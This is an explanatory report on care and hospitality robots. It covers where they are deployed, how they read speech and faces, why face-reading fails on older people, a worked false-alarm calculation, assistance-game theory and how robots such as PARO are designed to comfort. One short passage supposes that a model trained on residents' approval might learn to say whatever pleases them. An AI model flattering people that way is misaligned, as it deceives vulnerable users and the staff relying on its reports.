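# Care and hospitality robots: how machines are built to understand and comfort people, and whether that leads them to bond

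## What are care and hospitality robots, and what is claimed about them?

Care robots are machines that support or look after sick, disabled, old or otherwise vulnerable people. Hospitality robots receive, guide, serve or entertain guests in hotels, restaurants and similar places. Both are service robots, which the International Federation of Robotics (2026), the industry's trade body, defines as robots that do useful tasks for people or equipment, in private or professional use. The federation takes this definition from the International Organization for Standardization, and counts factory arms separately, as industrial robots.

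A socially assistive robot helps people mainly through talk, gesture and company rather than physical work. People who speak of robots that comfort or understand someone usually mean this kind, though some robots both chat and carry things.

### What the robots do, and what they look like

The most visible job of these robots is keeping people company. They play music, lead games, hold conversations or react to a pat with a noise. A related job is prompting people to eat, drink, take medicine or exercise, and the robot may show the exercises on a screen.

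Bodily care requires different machines. The Korea Times' *Next-gen robots step in to assist Korea's elderly and disabled* (2026) describes a showcase in Seoul on 16 September. Developers there presented six machines, none of them humanoid: a small indoor robot that supports patients on the way to the bathroom and can cross a 100-millimetre step, a capsule-shaped shower chair for bedridden people, a sliding transfer system for cramped homes, a feeding unit, a device that processes excretion, and a bed that shifts the patient's posture to help prevent pressure sores.

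Robots also fetch and carry, work that care homes and hotels have in common. Four homes for the elderly in Slovenia are now introducing robots that take dirty linen to the laundry and bring it back clean. Delo's *Robot lahko dviguje tovor, ne more pa nadomestiti človeške topline*, a newspaper report, adds that one robot can stack meal trays on a trolley and send it up in the lift, and another can take the trays round the rooms. Hotels also want robots at reception. Pudu Robotics, a Chinese robot maker, plans a hotel near Shenzhen with robots in every major service, from check-in to cleaning, and promised a trial opening by the end of the year (Pudu Robotics, 2026).

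Care and hospitality robots vary in shape as much as in the jobs they do. Some resemble pets or dolls, some sit on a table, and some are little more than a wheeled post with an arm. Humanoids have a head, a trunk and two arms, and move on legs or wheels. Momotaz Begum, a computer scientist at the University of New Hampshire, asked focus groups of older adults in memory-care units what they would like at home, and many preferred something pet-like. The robot her laboratory later tested reminded them of a coat hanger, but she told the news agency AP that looks had turned out not to matter. Tabletop companions such as ElliQ did not suit her purpose, because they cannot move about and a family carer does far more than keep someone company. A humanoid that trips can hurt a person with limited mobility, and Aaron Edsinger, who heads the robot maker Hello Robot, said that a human shape raises expectations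 that a maker will find very hard to meet.

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Transport and logistics made up 47% of the market. Hospitality came second, mostly with machines for guidance, information and telepresence. About 7,000 were full-size humanoids, meaning those taller than 140 centimetres, and the federation noted that current uses often require a person to steer the machine remotely. These figures come from a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation does not scale them up to the whole industry. Care robots are still rare in private homes. The International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025) recorded 536 sales of robots for care at home in 2024, out of some 20 million consumer robots. That count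 excludes robots bought by care homes and hospitals.

### Where they work in 2026, and who does the rest

The Shenzhen Nursing Home in southern China has brought in robots from nearby companies since 2019. By August 2026, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, a humanoid was leading residents through tai chi, another machine was playing Chinese chess with them, and a third was reciting poetry. After a woman finished telling a story from her youth to Wukong, a small walking robot from the company UBTECH, it briefly summarised her feelings and offered a few words of comfort. A wheeled humanoid, X Square 0755, delivered necessities, folded clothes and tidied tabletops. In July, a local newspaper notice, 深圳特区报's *智能机器人“化身”养老护理员* (2026), had given 0755 as the staff number of a robot care worker at the city's social welfare service centre, whose duties were making rounds, delivering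 items and keeping people company by talking.

It is hard to judge how much of this the Shenzhen robots do without help, because Global Times did not report how often staff step in, and one of the robots it described had arrived only that morning. The home's vice-president said that robots play a growing part in psychological counselling and daily companionship. An analyst at the market-research firm IDC told the newspaper that large-scale use is still in development.

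In Singapore, robots are being tested in a narrower job, getting quiet people to join in group conversations and games. The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* describes a study launched on 30 January 2026 with around 70 seniors at four care centres, planned to run for about six months. The eldercare agency PCF Sparkle Care and the Singapore University of Social Sciences want to know whether two small robots, Lovot and Kebbi, make quiet people more willing to take part. Lovot stands just under knee height, moves on wheels and flaps its arms. It cannot talk, so it answers speech with baby-like noises. It recognises faces and varies its reactions with a person's expression and tone of voice. A Lovot cost the agency about S$14,000 and a Kebbi about S$2,000. Staff still do all the supervising and make all the decisions, and the agency does not plan to cut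 their number as a result of the study. Data from the robots' cameras, along with interviews and surveys, will help the agency decide whether to keep the robots.

Mirokai, a robot about four feet tall from Enchanted Tools, entertains clients at Live Oak Adult Day Services in San Jose, California. It plays music, runs trivia games and tells jokes for the clients, most of whom have mild to moderate dementia. In CBS News' *Bay Area adult day care center uses AI-powered robot to entertain clients*, a member of the centre's staff said that the robot provides entertainment and conversation, which gives the human carers more time for hands-on care. The robot can cost up to $80,000.

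The New Hampshire case is the only one of these in a private home. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), which carried AP's report on 29 May, describes Brian Marquis, who is 59 and has dementia and a traumatic brain injury, and his wife Brenda, who uses a motorised wheelchair. Their robot is a Stretch 4, which Hello Robot makes and sells for nearly $30,000. Begum's laboratory runs the pilot with federal research money. Several times a day the robot rolls out of the hallway and prompts Brian to exercise, eat or drink. It uses its own cameras and sensors, along with others around the home, to work out where it is and who is in the room. The prompts follow a programmed care protocol that hangs on the couple's wall. For example, the robot reminds Brian to wash only after he has gone into the bathroom. The standard model also has a gripper that can fetch a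 water bottle and hold it while someone drinks through a straw. Brenda told AP that the robot has freed her from hours of daily work and she can now leave Brian with it while she shops.

That is a lot of trust to place in a set of timed and triggered reminders. This case also has the clearest division of labour of these examples, because people decided beforehand what Brian needs and the robot detects when to prompt him.

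Less of what hotel robots do could be called care. In October the supplier YYForce (2026) announced a partnership with two Singapore hotels on one site, the Novotel and the Mercure on Stevens, which have a combined 772 rooms. In the first phase, robots will make deliveries to guests, move food and drink, do scheduled cleaning and support the concierge. A further release, YYForce (2026), put the fleet at 11 robots under a 24-month contract. The robots call the lifts themselves, and a link to the hotels' telephone exchange automatically notifies guests' rooms. The plan is for hotel staff to spend the time saved with guests. Humanoids belong to a separate, later phase, for which YYForce wants to gather observations of how staff do housekeeping and banquet work. All of this comes from the seller's announcements, which describe what the company has undertaken to provide, not yet how the robots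 have performed.

Restaurants have automated more, but they still need people. At a noodle shop in Beijing that began trials on 14 August, machines mix the dough, cook the noodles and add the broth, and a wheeled robot brings the bowl to the table in a little over three minutes. One or two staff are on duty to load ingredients, portion drinks and clear tables (Tao, 2026, *Robot-run noodle shop begins trial in Beijing*). The operator is testing humanoids for some of that work, according to The Straits Times' *At this Beijing restaurant, robots make and cook your noodles*. In a Shenzhen park, a humanoid already makes up to 300 cups of coffee a day, while a person refills the beans and empties the grounds. Its maker told AFP that it has 200 such robot servers at work in China (*Chinese robots learn from humans in tech hub Shenzhen*, 2026).

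Humanoids cope badly in care homes, where objects can't all be kept in the same place as they can at a coffee stand. *日本試用ZEALS人形機械人D1*, an article on the Chinese technology site 中關村在線, describes a trial of the humanoid D1 at a Tokyo care home. D1 followed spoken commands and handed over objects correctly, but when it tried to pour from a glass jug, its arm shook and it repeatedly spilled the liquid. Technicians at the trial conceded that practical use was some way off. Companies are still investing in humanoids for care. Charm Care, which runs private homes for the elderly in Japan, is putting ¥300 million into the humanoid maker donut robotics, and the two companies have worked together on trials since July, according to their press release in APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026).

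### Why operators buy them

Care providers nearly always cite a lack of staff as their reason for using robots. South Korea's Ministry of Health and Welfare, citing projections by the Korea Development Institute and the Bank of Korea, warns of a possible shortage of 990,000 care workers by 2043. As background to the warning, Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea turns to AI, robots to tackle looming care worker shortage* (2026) reports that 63% of workers in long-term care facilities are in their sixties or older, and that 62% of care workers have pain in muscles or joints. Older people in the state's home-care programme typically see a carer once or twice a week, for 30 minutes to an hour. The government plans to test home sensors in 400 households first and to bring mobile care robots into homes from 2030, while people continue to provide the services that need a personal touch.

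AP attributed the shortage of home aides in the United States to low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads. Robots don't directly change any of these, but they can take over some tasks, and which tasks they take over matters a great deal. A companion robot frees a carer's attention for an hour, while a transfer system or turning bed spares her back. The Korean figures on age and pain mainly support the use of transfer systems and turning beds, but much of the publicity goes to companion robots.

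Hotels are more open about wanting to cut costs. Before the rollout, YYForce projected that operating costs in selected departments would be about 10% lower, including the cost of the robots. The partners have not yet checked this against results. Hunguest Hotels, a Hungarian chain with cleaning robots in 17 of its hotels, told the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita (*Roboty wchodzą do hoteli. Technologia może zastąpić ludzką gościnność*) that the robots give employees more time to talk with guests, a reason care homes would recognise.

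### The claim that robots will come to care

Some makers expect this work to do much more than save labour. Hanson Robotics, which makes the humanoid Sophia, states that in time its robots "will come to understand and care about humans" by building meaningful relationships with the people they meet. The company's founder, David Hanson, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel have argued that robots can learn this by caring for and serving people.

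The company describes Sophia's present abilities more modestly. For prepared speeches she uses a mix of scripted dialogue and AI under a technician's control. A person steers her wheeled base remotely, and two employees normally travel with her. The claim is therefore a forecast. It also combines four questions: how accurately robots would "understand" people, whether a "relationship" would exist on both sides or only one, whether robots would "care about humans" in the sense of being devoted to one resident, and whether they would feel goodwill towards everybody.

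Affect recognition means estimating someone's emotional state from their face, voice, words, posture or body signals. Researchers can measure a robot's accuracy by comparing its estimates with what the person reports. UBTECH told Global Times that its model recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. Even if the model were that accurate in a noisy dayroom, this would not show that it feels concern for the people there, since con artists also read people well.

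Whether a person bonds with a robot is a question about the person. Psychologists use "attachment" to mean seeking out a particular other for safety when in distress and exploring from that secure base. Delight is easier to produce than attachment. A 94-year-old woman told CBS News that seeing the robot Mirokai was the highlight of her life, but her remark does not establish a lasting bond. People can also bond with something that does not understand them much, as they do when they grow fond of dolls.

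A robot's bond to a person would have to be selective, meaning that this person matters to the robot's own condition in a way that no similar person would. Recognition alone is not enough. Lovot can recognise a face and respond to that person's mood, and a robot that stores a record of someone's identity, habits and past interactions (a user model) can greet her by name and ask after her grandson. A second robot with a copy of that record would do the same.

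The last question is whether training an AI for a caring role changes its values in general. Many robots now run on foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can use for many tasks. Training for a caring role might change how such a model behaves when it writes software or advises a business. This would be an example of generalisation, in which a model applies what it learned to situations outside its training. Such generalisation does not require the model to bond with anyone. A model could treat strangers well without preferring any of them, and a robot devoted to one resident could be indifferent to the others. Training on residents' approval might instead teach the model to say whatever pleases them.

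## How does a care robot work out what a person needs?

The robot in the Marquis home has little to work out, because people wrote its care protocol in advance. A conversational robot has no such protocol for most of what it hears. If a woman in a care home tells it, "I want to go home," she may be cold, in pain, frightened, or tired of the noise in the corridor, and the useful response is different in each case.

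### From sensor to guess

The robot's microphone picks up a person's voice, and a speech recogniser turns it into text. A camera supplies images, and one program finds the face in them and compares it with stored faces to identify the person. Another program does affect recognition, which means it estimates the person's emotion, and outputs a label such as "sad" with a confidence score. Some robots also have touch sensors that detect whether the person is stroking or gripping the robot.

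Software then assembles a prompt for the foundation model. The prompt might contain her words, her name, the time, the label "sad" and a few lines from her user model, such as that her daughter visits on Sundays. The model generates a reply, sometimes with a command from a short list, such as to play music or call a nurse, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. Usually no step explicitly estimates what she wants. If the reply is "Your daughter is coming on Sunday", the system has in effect treated her as lonely, and the staff can't see which other explanations, if any, it ranked lower.

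Of these components, Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026) judged speech interaction relatively mature in their June Perspective article, *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*. They found less progress in combining several senses, in physical action, and in standard ways for carers or clinicians to oversee the robot. Most projects add a language model to an existing humanoid or tabletop robot, such as Pepper or NAO, and leave its movement and control software largely unchanged. These robots can talk about almost anything but have a limited understanding of their surroundings. Some systems track faces, mirror expressions or use a person's gaze to decide which of several characters should answer, but these cues mostly just add detail to the language model's prompt or help manage turn-taking in conversation.

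A care robot therefore works out what a person needs mostly from what the person says. This is a problem in dementia care, because language processing, the robot's most mature component, has little to interpret when a resident has lost much of her speech.

The user model can make up for some of this. Qiu and colleagues describe systems that store earlier conversations, adjust how long they wait for a reply, and choose topics and a voice style to suit the person. With a good record, the robot could connect "home" with the house where the woman grew up rather than the flat she left last year. A wrong entry will distort every later guess until someone corrects it, and the woman may not be able to. People also want some control over how a robot acts on its guesses. In one study that Qiu and colleagues cite, older adults who drew pictures with a robot preferred approving its suggestions to letting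 it decide. The record is also intimate personal data, so privacy law applies.

MEMOR-E, a robot dog with a tablet on its head, has an unusually explicit inference step. Smaili, Sadikoglu and Senanayake (2026), in *MEMOR-E*, trained classifiers on transcripts of people doing standard language tests, such as describing a picture of children stealing cookies. Each classifier outputs a probability that the speaker has Alzheimer's disease. The researchers trained five versions on different portions of the data and combined their outputs into a severity index:

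severity = α × (average probability) + β × (share of versions voting for Alzheimer's) − γ × (variance between versions)

The weights α, β and γ are fixed, so the same transcript always gives the same score. The robot passes this score and other numerical summaries, but never the transcript, to a small onboard language model, which recommends features from a fixed list: reminders, a scheduler, two games, and family photos and videos.

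On the picture test, the classifier correctly identified 74% of the Alzheimer's transcripts and 86% of the healthy ones. It scored 100% on three other tests, but a language model had written the "healthy" answers for those, and Smaili and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to artefacts in that synthetic data. Even a flawless version would estimate how impaired someone is, which helps in choosing a suitable game but doesn't explain why that person wants to go home tonight.

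### Where the conversation breaks down

Errors early in the chain carry through to the end. If the speech recogniser wrongly transcribes a person's words as "I want to phone", the language model will give a fluent reply to a request the person didn't make.

Qiu and colleagues collected the failures that researchers have documented with older users. In open-ended conversations between Swedish older adults and a robot running GPT-3.5, the robot often interrupted people. Its replies were sometimes slow, repetitive or incoherent, and it made language errors and gave outdated information. In a retirement home, delays and speech breakdowns disrupted sessions that residents otherwise liked. Staff and users in dementia care also reported trouble with accents and background noise.

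One humanoid robot led reflective conversations with older adults. Its software sorted each remark into a known type of request, or gave a safe stock reply when no type matched with enough confidence. It gave the stock reply to 47% of the logged inputs. According to Qiu and colleagues, few projects report failure rates or how often a person had to step in, so nobody can tell whether 47% is unusually bad.

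Some failures concern emotion rather than words. Older people who talked with an android described it as a good listener, but it sometimes responded with the wrong feeling or at the wrong moment, which broke the rapport. Other failures come from what the user has to do. In a dementia care experiment that compared a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a physical robot, people talked readily to all three, but the robot took more effort to use because they had to remember a name to wake it up.

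GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models should produce fewer incoherent sentences. In one geriatric day-care unit, adding a language model to a robot reduced how often it failed to understand people. Interruptions are harder to fix with a better language model, because other software usually decides when a speaker has finished. If that software relies on a simple timer, it can treat a four-second pause to find a word as the end of what the person is saying.

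### What a face can tell

If speech fails, the robot can still try to read the person's face. Engineers train it to recognise emotions from labelled examples. In *Bridging the gap in FER*, Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) used 257,168 photographs from AffectNet, a large collection of face photographs from the internet. They cropped each picture to the face, levelled the eyes and resized the result. They then took neural networks already trained on general images and gave them a new final layer with one output each for neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, anger and disgust. Training adjusted the networks to give a higher probability to the label a human annotator had chosen. Voice classifiers are trained the same way, but on recordings, using patterns of pitch, loudness and pace instead of facial features.

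The labels are the weak point, because an annotator who marks a photograph "sad" is judging how the face looks and cannot ask the person in it. A high score on such data means that the software's answers match onlookers' opinions. UBTECH's claim of over 90% accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless the company says whose judgement it used as the standard.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews the evidence on how often the emotions onlookers see in people's expressions match what those people feel. It separates two requirements. An expression is reliable if people usually make it when they have the feeling, and specific if they rarely make it otherwise. A robot that infers sadness from a frown needs frowns to be both reliable and specific signs of sadness.

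People often feel an emotion without making the expected face. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which the expected face appeared in only about 19% of emotional episodes on average. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.32. In one field study, only 8 of 55 judo fighters produced the supposedly genuine smile, with crinkled eyes, after winning a match, and all eight did so while interacting with other people. Most studies did not report how often the expression appeared without the emotion, so there is little evidence on whether a given face indicates a particular emotion. Barrett and colleagues concluded that commercial systems detect facial movements, and that it is premature to infer feelings from those movements alone.

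A large later experiment gives more support to inferring feelings from expressions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* covers reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. Researchers could very accurately predict the average feelings viewers reported for a video from the expressions it produced. But individuals varied widely, so the same accuracy may not be possible for a care robot, which has to work out what one person feels at a particular moment.

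Context helps human observers a great deal. *Context Reconsidered* uses a close-up of a woman's face that seems to show a different emotion once the viewer learns that she is Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. Even professional actors do not make one standard face for each emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* tested 13 emotion categories in posed photographs and found moderate reliability and specificity only for fear, happiness and surprise. These findings favour giving a foundation model the person's words, the time of day and the person's history along with the facial label. The added context does not help much if the label is wrong, as it often is for older faces.

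*Faces or Models?* (Wang, 2026) tested five publicly available models that label facial expressions, using 2,052 studio photographs of 171 adults aged 19 to 80. All five were less accurate on older faces, by 11.7 to 15.2 percentage points. One model's accuracy fell from 92.0% on young adults to 78.2% on people aged 69 and over. The models trained on AffectNet labelled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62% of the time. This error would be especially serious in a care robot, because residents' faces are neutral for most of the day.

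Human raters also scored 8.6 points lower on the older faces, so part of the gap comes from the faces themselves. In *Through a glass darkly*, Freudenberg, Adams and colleagues (2015) showed neutral portraits to 45 people and an automatic system, and both rated the old faces as showing more emotion than the young ones. They attributed this to wrinkles and folds, which can resemble a frown or a smile. Wang rejects the wrinkle explanation and attributes much of the models' deficit to their final layer, which turns facial features into a label. Refitting only that layer on older faces shrank the gap from between 11 and 21 points to 4 points or less. If that holds up, the problem can be largely fixed with little computing. Gaya-Morey and colleagues also improved results on older faces by giving age more weight in training. Wang's study is a single-author preprint, and both studies tested older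 people with the same set of posed studio photographs, which are easier to read than a tired face in poor light.

Dementia also makes faces harder for software to read. Many face-reading systems begin by locating landmarks such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tested seven methods of doing this on 86 older adults, of whom 42 had dementia and lived in long-term care. One method located the landmarks accurately enough in 82% of frontal pictures of the healthy group, but in only 62% of frontal pictures of the group with dementia. Retraining improved the results for both groups, but a gap remained.

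Pain detection looks better. *Computer Mediated Automatic Detection of Pain-Related Behavior* describes a system developed partly on videos of older people, with and without dementia, during physiotherapy. It separated painful from painless frames about equally well in both groups, scoring 0.86 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The system was again judged against coded facial movements, not the pain people felt. But many people with severe dementia cannot report pain, and a coded grimace may be the best evidence available. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* found that one commercial program, FaceReader 7, was at best semi-automatic and still urgently needed a human observer.

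### A distress alarm on the night shift

Even a detector with respectable accuracy can produce mostly false alarms if distress is uncommon. Take an invented detector that catches 85% of distressed moments and wrongly raises an alarm in 10% of calm ones. Suppose that residents are distressed in 5% of the moments it checks. The chance that an alarm is real is then:

(0.85 × 0.05) ÷ (0.85 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.0425 ÷ 0.1375 ≈ 31%

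If the detector checked each resident in a 20-person home every ten minutes, it would make 1,200 checks in a ten-hour night.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident distressed | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Resident calm | 114 | 1,026 | 1,140 |
| Total | 165 | 1,035 | 1,200 |

The night carer receives an alarm about every three and a half minutes, and more than two-thirds are false. Responding to all of them would wake people and leave her little time for anything else, but if she learns to ignore alarms, she will also ignore the 51 real ones. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since the person is in distress in fewer than 1% of the checks that raise no alarm, though that still leaves nine missed cases.

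The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common distress is. If residents are distressed 1% of the time, as may be the case when most are asleep, only about 8% of alarms are real. Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than catching more distress. At the original 5%, half of the alarms would be real if the false alarm rate fell from 10% to about 4.5%. If it stayed at 10%, about two in three alarms would be false even if the detector caught every distressed moment. Designers can reduce false alarms by raising the score at which the alarm sounds, but the detector then misses more real cases, as Smaili and colleagues showed with their Alzheimer's classifier.

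Errors in reading older faces would make false alarms far more common. Suppose a home triggered the alarm whenever the system labelled a face "sad or angry", and the 62% error that Wang measured on neutral faces carried over to calm residents. The number of false alarms would rise from 114 to about 700. This illustrates the risk of a bad design rather than a forecast, since a sensible system would use video and other signals instead of a single frame.

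One way to reduce false alarms is for the robot to ask the person before it calls anyone. Suppose it asks "Are you all right?" and the answer separates distress from calm as well as the detector does, with independent errors. False alarms then drop from 114 to about 11, and nearly 80% of the remaining alarms are real, but the system misses about 17 distressed moments instead of nine. Asking is also less suitable at three in the morning, when the question may wake and upset someone.

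### Why a robot has reason to ask

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal account of when a machine should ask, using what researchers now usually call an assistance game. Earlier methods let a robot watch someone act and infer which goal would explain those actions. If the robot then adopted that goal as its own, it would watch a person make coffee and try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to get the person what she wants, and it has to learn what that is.

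Formally, the game is a tuple ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩. S is the set of possible states of the world. Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions. Θ is the set of possible preferences, and θ is the one the person actually has. R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward for a state and a pair of actions under that preference. P₀ is the probability distribution over starting states and preferences, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

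At the start, the person observes θ and the robot does not. At each step, both see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected total of discounted rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the robot needs to keep track of only the current state and its belief, which is a probability for each possible θ. Because they share the reward, both gain when the person teaches the robot about θ, and no one has to program the teaching or the learning.

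In one example, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot that watches her can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Let θ be the value she puts on a paperclip and 1 − θ the value she puts on a staple. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples and would make two of them if she were working alone. A robot that took this choice at face value would infer a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. She does better to make one of each. Her own output is then worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

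A robot can use the same reasoning to decide whether to ask a person what she needs. Suppose it gives a 60% probability that the woman who wants to go home would like company and a 40% probability that she would like quiet. The right response is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and asking subtracts 0.1 because the question is a nuisance. If the robot acts at once, it can expect 0.6. If it asks and she answers correctly, it gets 0.9. If it were already 95% sure, it would do better to act at once, because it could expect 0.95. The robot should therefore ask only when the expected improvement in its response outweighs the nuisance of the question.

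This reasoning fits less well when the person has dementia. The definition assumes that θ, the person's objective, is fixed and that the person observes it. But a resident may want to leave at nine, have forgotten by ten and be distressed again at eleven. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a new θ in every round, possibly from a process that changes over time, but still assumes that the person observes each one. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also assumes that the human knows the objective.

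The assumption most in doubt here is that the woman can say what she needs. She may feel that something is wrong without knowing what, and "I want to go home" may be the nearest words she can find. If her answer to the robot's question matches her need only 70% of the time, the expected value of asking drops to 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, the same as if the robot hadn't asked. It would then do better to check for pain or cold, or to fetch someone who knows her.

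The robot also needs an assumption about how closely people's actions follow their preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption in simulations. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from watching, and one that expected perfect choices could not tell many preferences apart, so an assumption between the two worked best. For a resident with dementia, the right assumption probably changes from hour to hour, and a robot that mistakes her wandering for a deliberate attempt to leave will help her towards the door.

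A deeper problem is that a person's present wish may conflict with what she wanted for most of her life. For example, a woman who always refused sedatives may now ask for one. The game takes θ as given, so it doesn't determine which preference should count. Someone has to decide that before the robot can infer anything.

Assistance games are also still some way from being used in care. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work mostly used small grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible preferences and goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ possible preferences but is still a simulation. Qiu and colleagues list five roles for foundation models in care robots, from conversation to physical assistance, and solving assistance games is not among them. Today's robots ask a question when a designer's rule calls for it or when their language model happens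 to generate one.

A care home also has more than one person whose wishes count. The resident wants to leave, her daughter wants her safe, and the night carer wants the corridor quiet. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the framework to several people with different payoffs. It shows that people may then have reason to misrepresent what they want in order to sway the robot, a known problem in voting theory. In the version the paper analyses, the robot maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, so the daughter and the carer together could outweigh the resident on how she spends her own evening.

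## How is a robot made to comfort people?

A robot can calm someone without knowing why they are upset. PARO, a robot seal for hospitals and care homes, cannot follow a conversation, and Lovot cannot talk. Their makers rely on features that affect people whether or not the robot correctly guesses their feelings.

### Features that comfort

The most basic technique is a prompt response. If a robot moves or murmurs as soon as someone strokes it, she takes this as a response to her, whereas five seconds later it would look like a coincidence. People readily build a relationship out of such responses. Sharkey and Sharkey's *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* describes Melanie, a ten-year-old who took a robotic doll home for several weeks and thought it made more noises as time went on because it had come to know her.

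Eye contact has a similar effect. People usually look at whoever they are talking to, so a robot that turns its head towards a speaker appears to be listening. The Gulf Times reports that PARO looks at the person talking to it. To do this, PARO only has to locate the voice. The tabletop companion ElliQ turns slightly when its user enters the room. *Proactivity 101* (2019), a post by ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, describes this cue as a way to seem present without intruding.

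Some robots also mirror people's expressions, for example by smiling back. Friends do this without thinking, and it suggests that they share the feeling. Mirroring is riskier than turning the head, because it depends on affect recognition. If a robot relied on the face-reading models Wang tested, it would often look sad or angry when a resident was just sitting quietly.

A soft, warm body encourages people to hold a robot, and residents who have lost much of their language can still do this. Robots Guide lists an internal heater among the parts of PARO, a robot seal whose touch sensors are air-filled bags that give under the hand. Harder robots may not soothe people in the same way. *Effects of Robot-Assisted Activity for Elderly People and Nurses* cites a researcher who tried Sony's robot dog AIBO on a children's ward and found that it interested people at first but gave them none of the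 relaxation of stroking a real dog. Wada, Shibata and colleagues, who wrote the paper, developed PARO, so they had a competing design to defend.

Modelling a robot on a less familiar animal can keep expectations low. Takanori Shibata, PARO's designer, told the Gulf Times that people compared his robot dogs and cats with real ones and expected too much of them, but accepted the seal. Familiar animals can still appeal, though. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (Chi, Rébola and Malle, 2026) mentions an earlier survey in which 179 older adults and 105 carers rated a dozen animal robots, including PARO. Both groups liked a robot cat and dog from the Joy for All range best. Both findings could hold, since people can like how a robot looks without accepting how it behaves. A robot in the form of a small animal or child also gives people something to look after, which Chi and colleagues suggest may matter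 most to those with cognitive decline.

Robots can comfort people by remembering names and stories, because remembering normally takes effort. A neighbour who asks after someone's grandson by name shows that she was paying attention. Software can retrieve a name without effort, but people still seem to enjoy being remembered. *Smart Conversational Agents for Reminiscence* (2018) describes a trial of a digital pet that a human operator controlled. The participants liked its ability to "remember" things about them, such as a birthday, although that memory was a scripted reminder.

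The same review cites a study in which scripted agents that could start a conversation reduced loneliness more than those that waited. One likely reason is that withdrawn people seldom start conversations, and people with memory problems may forget that the robot can talk. But a robot that speaks first can also interrupt or nag.

### PARO

The robot PARO looks like a baby harp seal and weighs about 2.8 kilograms. Eight motors move its eyelids, eyes, neck and fins, and sensors beneath the fur detect touch, light, sound and posture. Wada and colleagues described the design in 2004, after trying the robot with 23 women at a Japanese day centre.

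Some of PARO's behaviour is reflex, such as looking towards a sudden loud noise. A daily rhythm also gives it needs such as sleep. The rest depends on internal states that the developers named after emotions. Each state is a number that rises or falls with stimulation and fades over time. One layer of software uses these numbers to pick a basic pattern of poses and movements, and another sets how fast and how often the motors perform it. PARO has few basic patterns, but the variations make it hard to predict, which makes it seem alive.

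PARO also learns. Its software gives stroking a positive value and beating a negative one, and links these values to what the robot was doing at the time. If an owner usually strokes PARO after it lifts its head and whimpers, PARO will do both more often. It can also learn a name after hearing it several times, which was useful in Spain, where "paro" means "stoppage" and the seal is called Nuka.

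PARO's numbers represent its own state, and no part of its design estimates the person's mood. Wada and colleagues expected people to interpret its movements using their own knowledge and experience.

### How well people read a robot cat

This is good enough for comfort, since it does no harm if someone takes a whimper for contentment when the developers meant it as a greeting. But a person has to understand a reminder to take her medicine. Chi and colleagues fitted a Joy for All cat with a collar that has lights and a small display, and gave it recordings of real meows and purrs. They then tested whether people could tell what the cat's signals meant.

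In an online experiment, 315 people over 65 imagined nine situations, such as petting the cat, and watched its signals on a screen. One group got all the signals, one got no sound, and one got no picture on the cat's display. Every group saw the collar lights. Participants wrote down what they thought the cat meant, and coders accepted any answer that was right or clearly defensible.

| Message | All signals | No sound | No display |
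|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys being petted | 83% | 79% | 88% |
| Wants to play | 71% | 80% | 52% |
| Time for medicine | 62% | 85% | 41% |
| Time to drink water | 47% | 67% | 20% |
| Hello, on being picked up | 7% | 13% | 6% |
| Median of all nine | 62% | 70% | 41% |

People understood the purring without a picture. For the medicine reminder, they relied on the picture of pills, and the meows apparently confused them, because they understood the reminder better without sound. With all the signals on, 38% still did not understand the reminder. In an earlier focus group, four people at a care home thought a flashing blue light, also meant as a medicine reminder, signaled a medical emergency.

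Lenient scoring makes some of the results look better than they are. When asked whether it had heard the doorbell, the cat was supposed to convey that it was checking, but most people thought it was telling them whether someone was at the door. This counted as correct for 92% of those who got all the signals, though Chi and colleagues still list the scenario as a failure. People improved in a second round, when they chose between possible meanings, although nobody had told them the right answers. Their median age was 70, but they were comfortable enough with computers to do an online study, so residents with dementia would probably do worse.

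### Hyodol

Hyodol is a soft South Korean doll, 20 inches tall, with the character of a grandchild. It can say when it is time for medicine. Officials give the dolls to older people who live alone. TaiwanPlus' *S. Korea Turns to AI Dolls To Keep Older People Company* reports that the country has close to 15,000 of the dolls.

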